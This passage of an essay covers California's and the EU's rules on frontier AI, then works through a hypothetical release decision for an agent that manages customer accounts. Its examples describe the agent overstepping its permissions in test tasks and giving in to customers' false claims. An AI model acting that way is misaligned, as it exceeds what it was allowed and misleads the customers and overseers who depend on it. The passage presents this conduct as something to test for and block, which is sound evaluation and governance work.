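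California's frontier AI act gives company policies more force than they had when Coggins and colleagues wrote. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation. Developers that make an important change to their framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The act does not require an independent audit, although developers must say how far they used outside evaluators. The act is also easier to enforce against a specific promise than a vague one, which could tempt companies to promise less.

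The EU's AI Act gives the authorities more direct power. The European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it does not comply. But the Act does not require a licence for every model before release, so the company still decides whether to launch.

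### One release from rule to decision

Suppose a company plans a 1 March release of an AI agent that will manage customers' accounts. The company writes its stopping rule in December, before anyone has tested the finished model.

Suppose a developer decides to measure how often its agent oversteps its permissions in 2,000 test tasks, and sets the limit at a true rate of 2%. The test only estimates that rate, so the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. If supporters of the release must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the agent can overstep in at most 29 tasks. If opponents must show with the same confidence that it is above 2%, they need at least 52. If the result is between 30 and 51, neither side can prove its case, so the release is blocked if supporters have the burden of proof and goes ahead if opponents do.

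The company puts the burden of proof on those who want to release. It also allows one retest, on new tasks, if the agent fails. Because a retest gives an unsafe agent a second chance to pass by luck, the company lowers the maximum to 27 for each test. An agent with a true rate of 2% then has less than a 4% chance of passing at least one of the two tests, while an agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 95% chance of passing the first.

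The head of testing, whose bonus does not depend on the launch, can halt the release. The chief executive can appeal, but only a committee of three outside directors can overrule the decision, and they must give their reasons in writing. The company will keep a record of every test result, objection and reply, and of the cost of each delay.

In February the agent oversteps in 34 tasks, or 1.7%. The product manager points out that 1.7% is below 2% and asks to go ahead with the release. The agent has still failed under the rule, because an agent with a true rate above 2% could easily overstep in only 34 tasks. The head of testing halts the release, and engineers spend three weeks on the fault, at a cost of $2m a week. In the retest the agent oversteps in 22 tasks and passes.

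Two of the ten expert testers are still uneasy. They write that the agent seems too willing to believe whatever a customer has just said, and no test measures this. The company has a rule for cases like this. Written objections from two testers delay the release by a week, during which the testers give examples and someone turns them into a quick test.

The company chose a one-week delay based on its records. Three of 20 similar objections in the past had turned out to be serious, so it estimates a 15% chance that a new one is. If an objection is serious, the company thinks a week gives it a 50% chance of finding and fixing the fault, which would otherwise cause $40m of harm. A week's delay therefore prevents an expected 0.15 × 0.5 × $40m = $3m of harm and costs $2m. The company will find nothing during most of these delays. The 15% is uncertain because it comes from only 20 cases, so the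 company plans to update it after every objection.

The testers write 200 conversations in which a customer insists on something false. The new agent gives in 76 times and the old one 42 times. If the two were equally likely to give in, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 5,000 such tests. If there had been no clear difference, the company would have gone ahead with the release at the end of the week and recorded a false alarm.

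The head of testing halts the release again. The chief executive appeals and proposes offering the agent only to business customers whose staff approve every change to an account. The directors agree, because a person would then check any false claim before the agent could act on it. They record their reasons and add the new test to the permanent set. They also decide, before the engineers start retraining the agent, that it can go on general release only if it gives in to no more than 25% of false claims.
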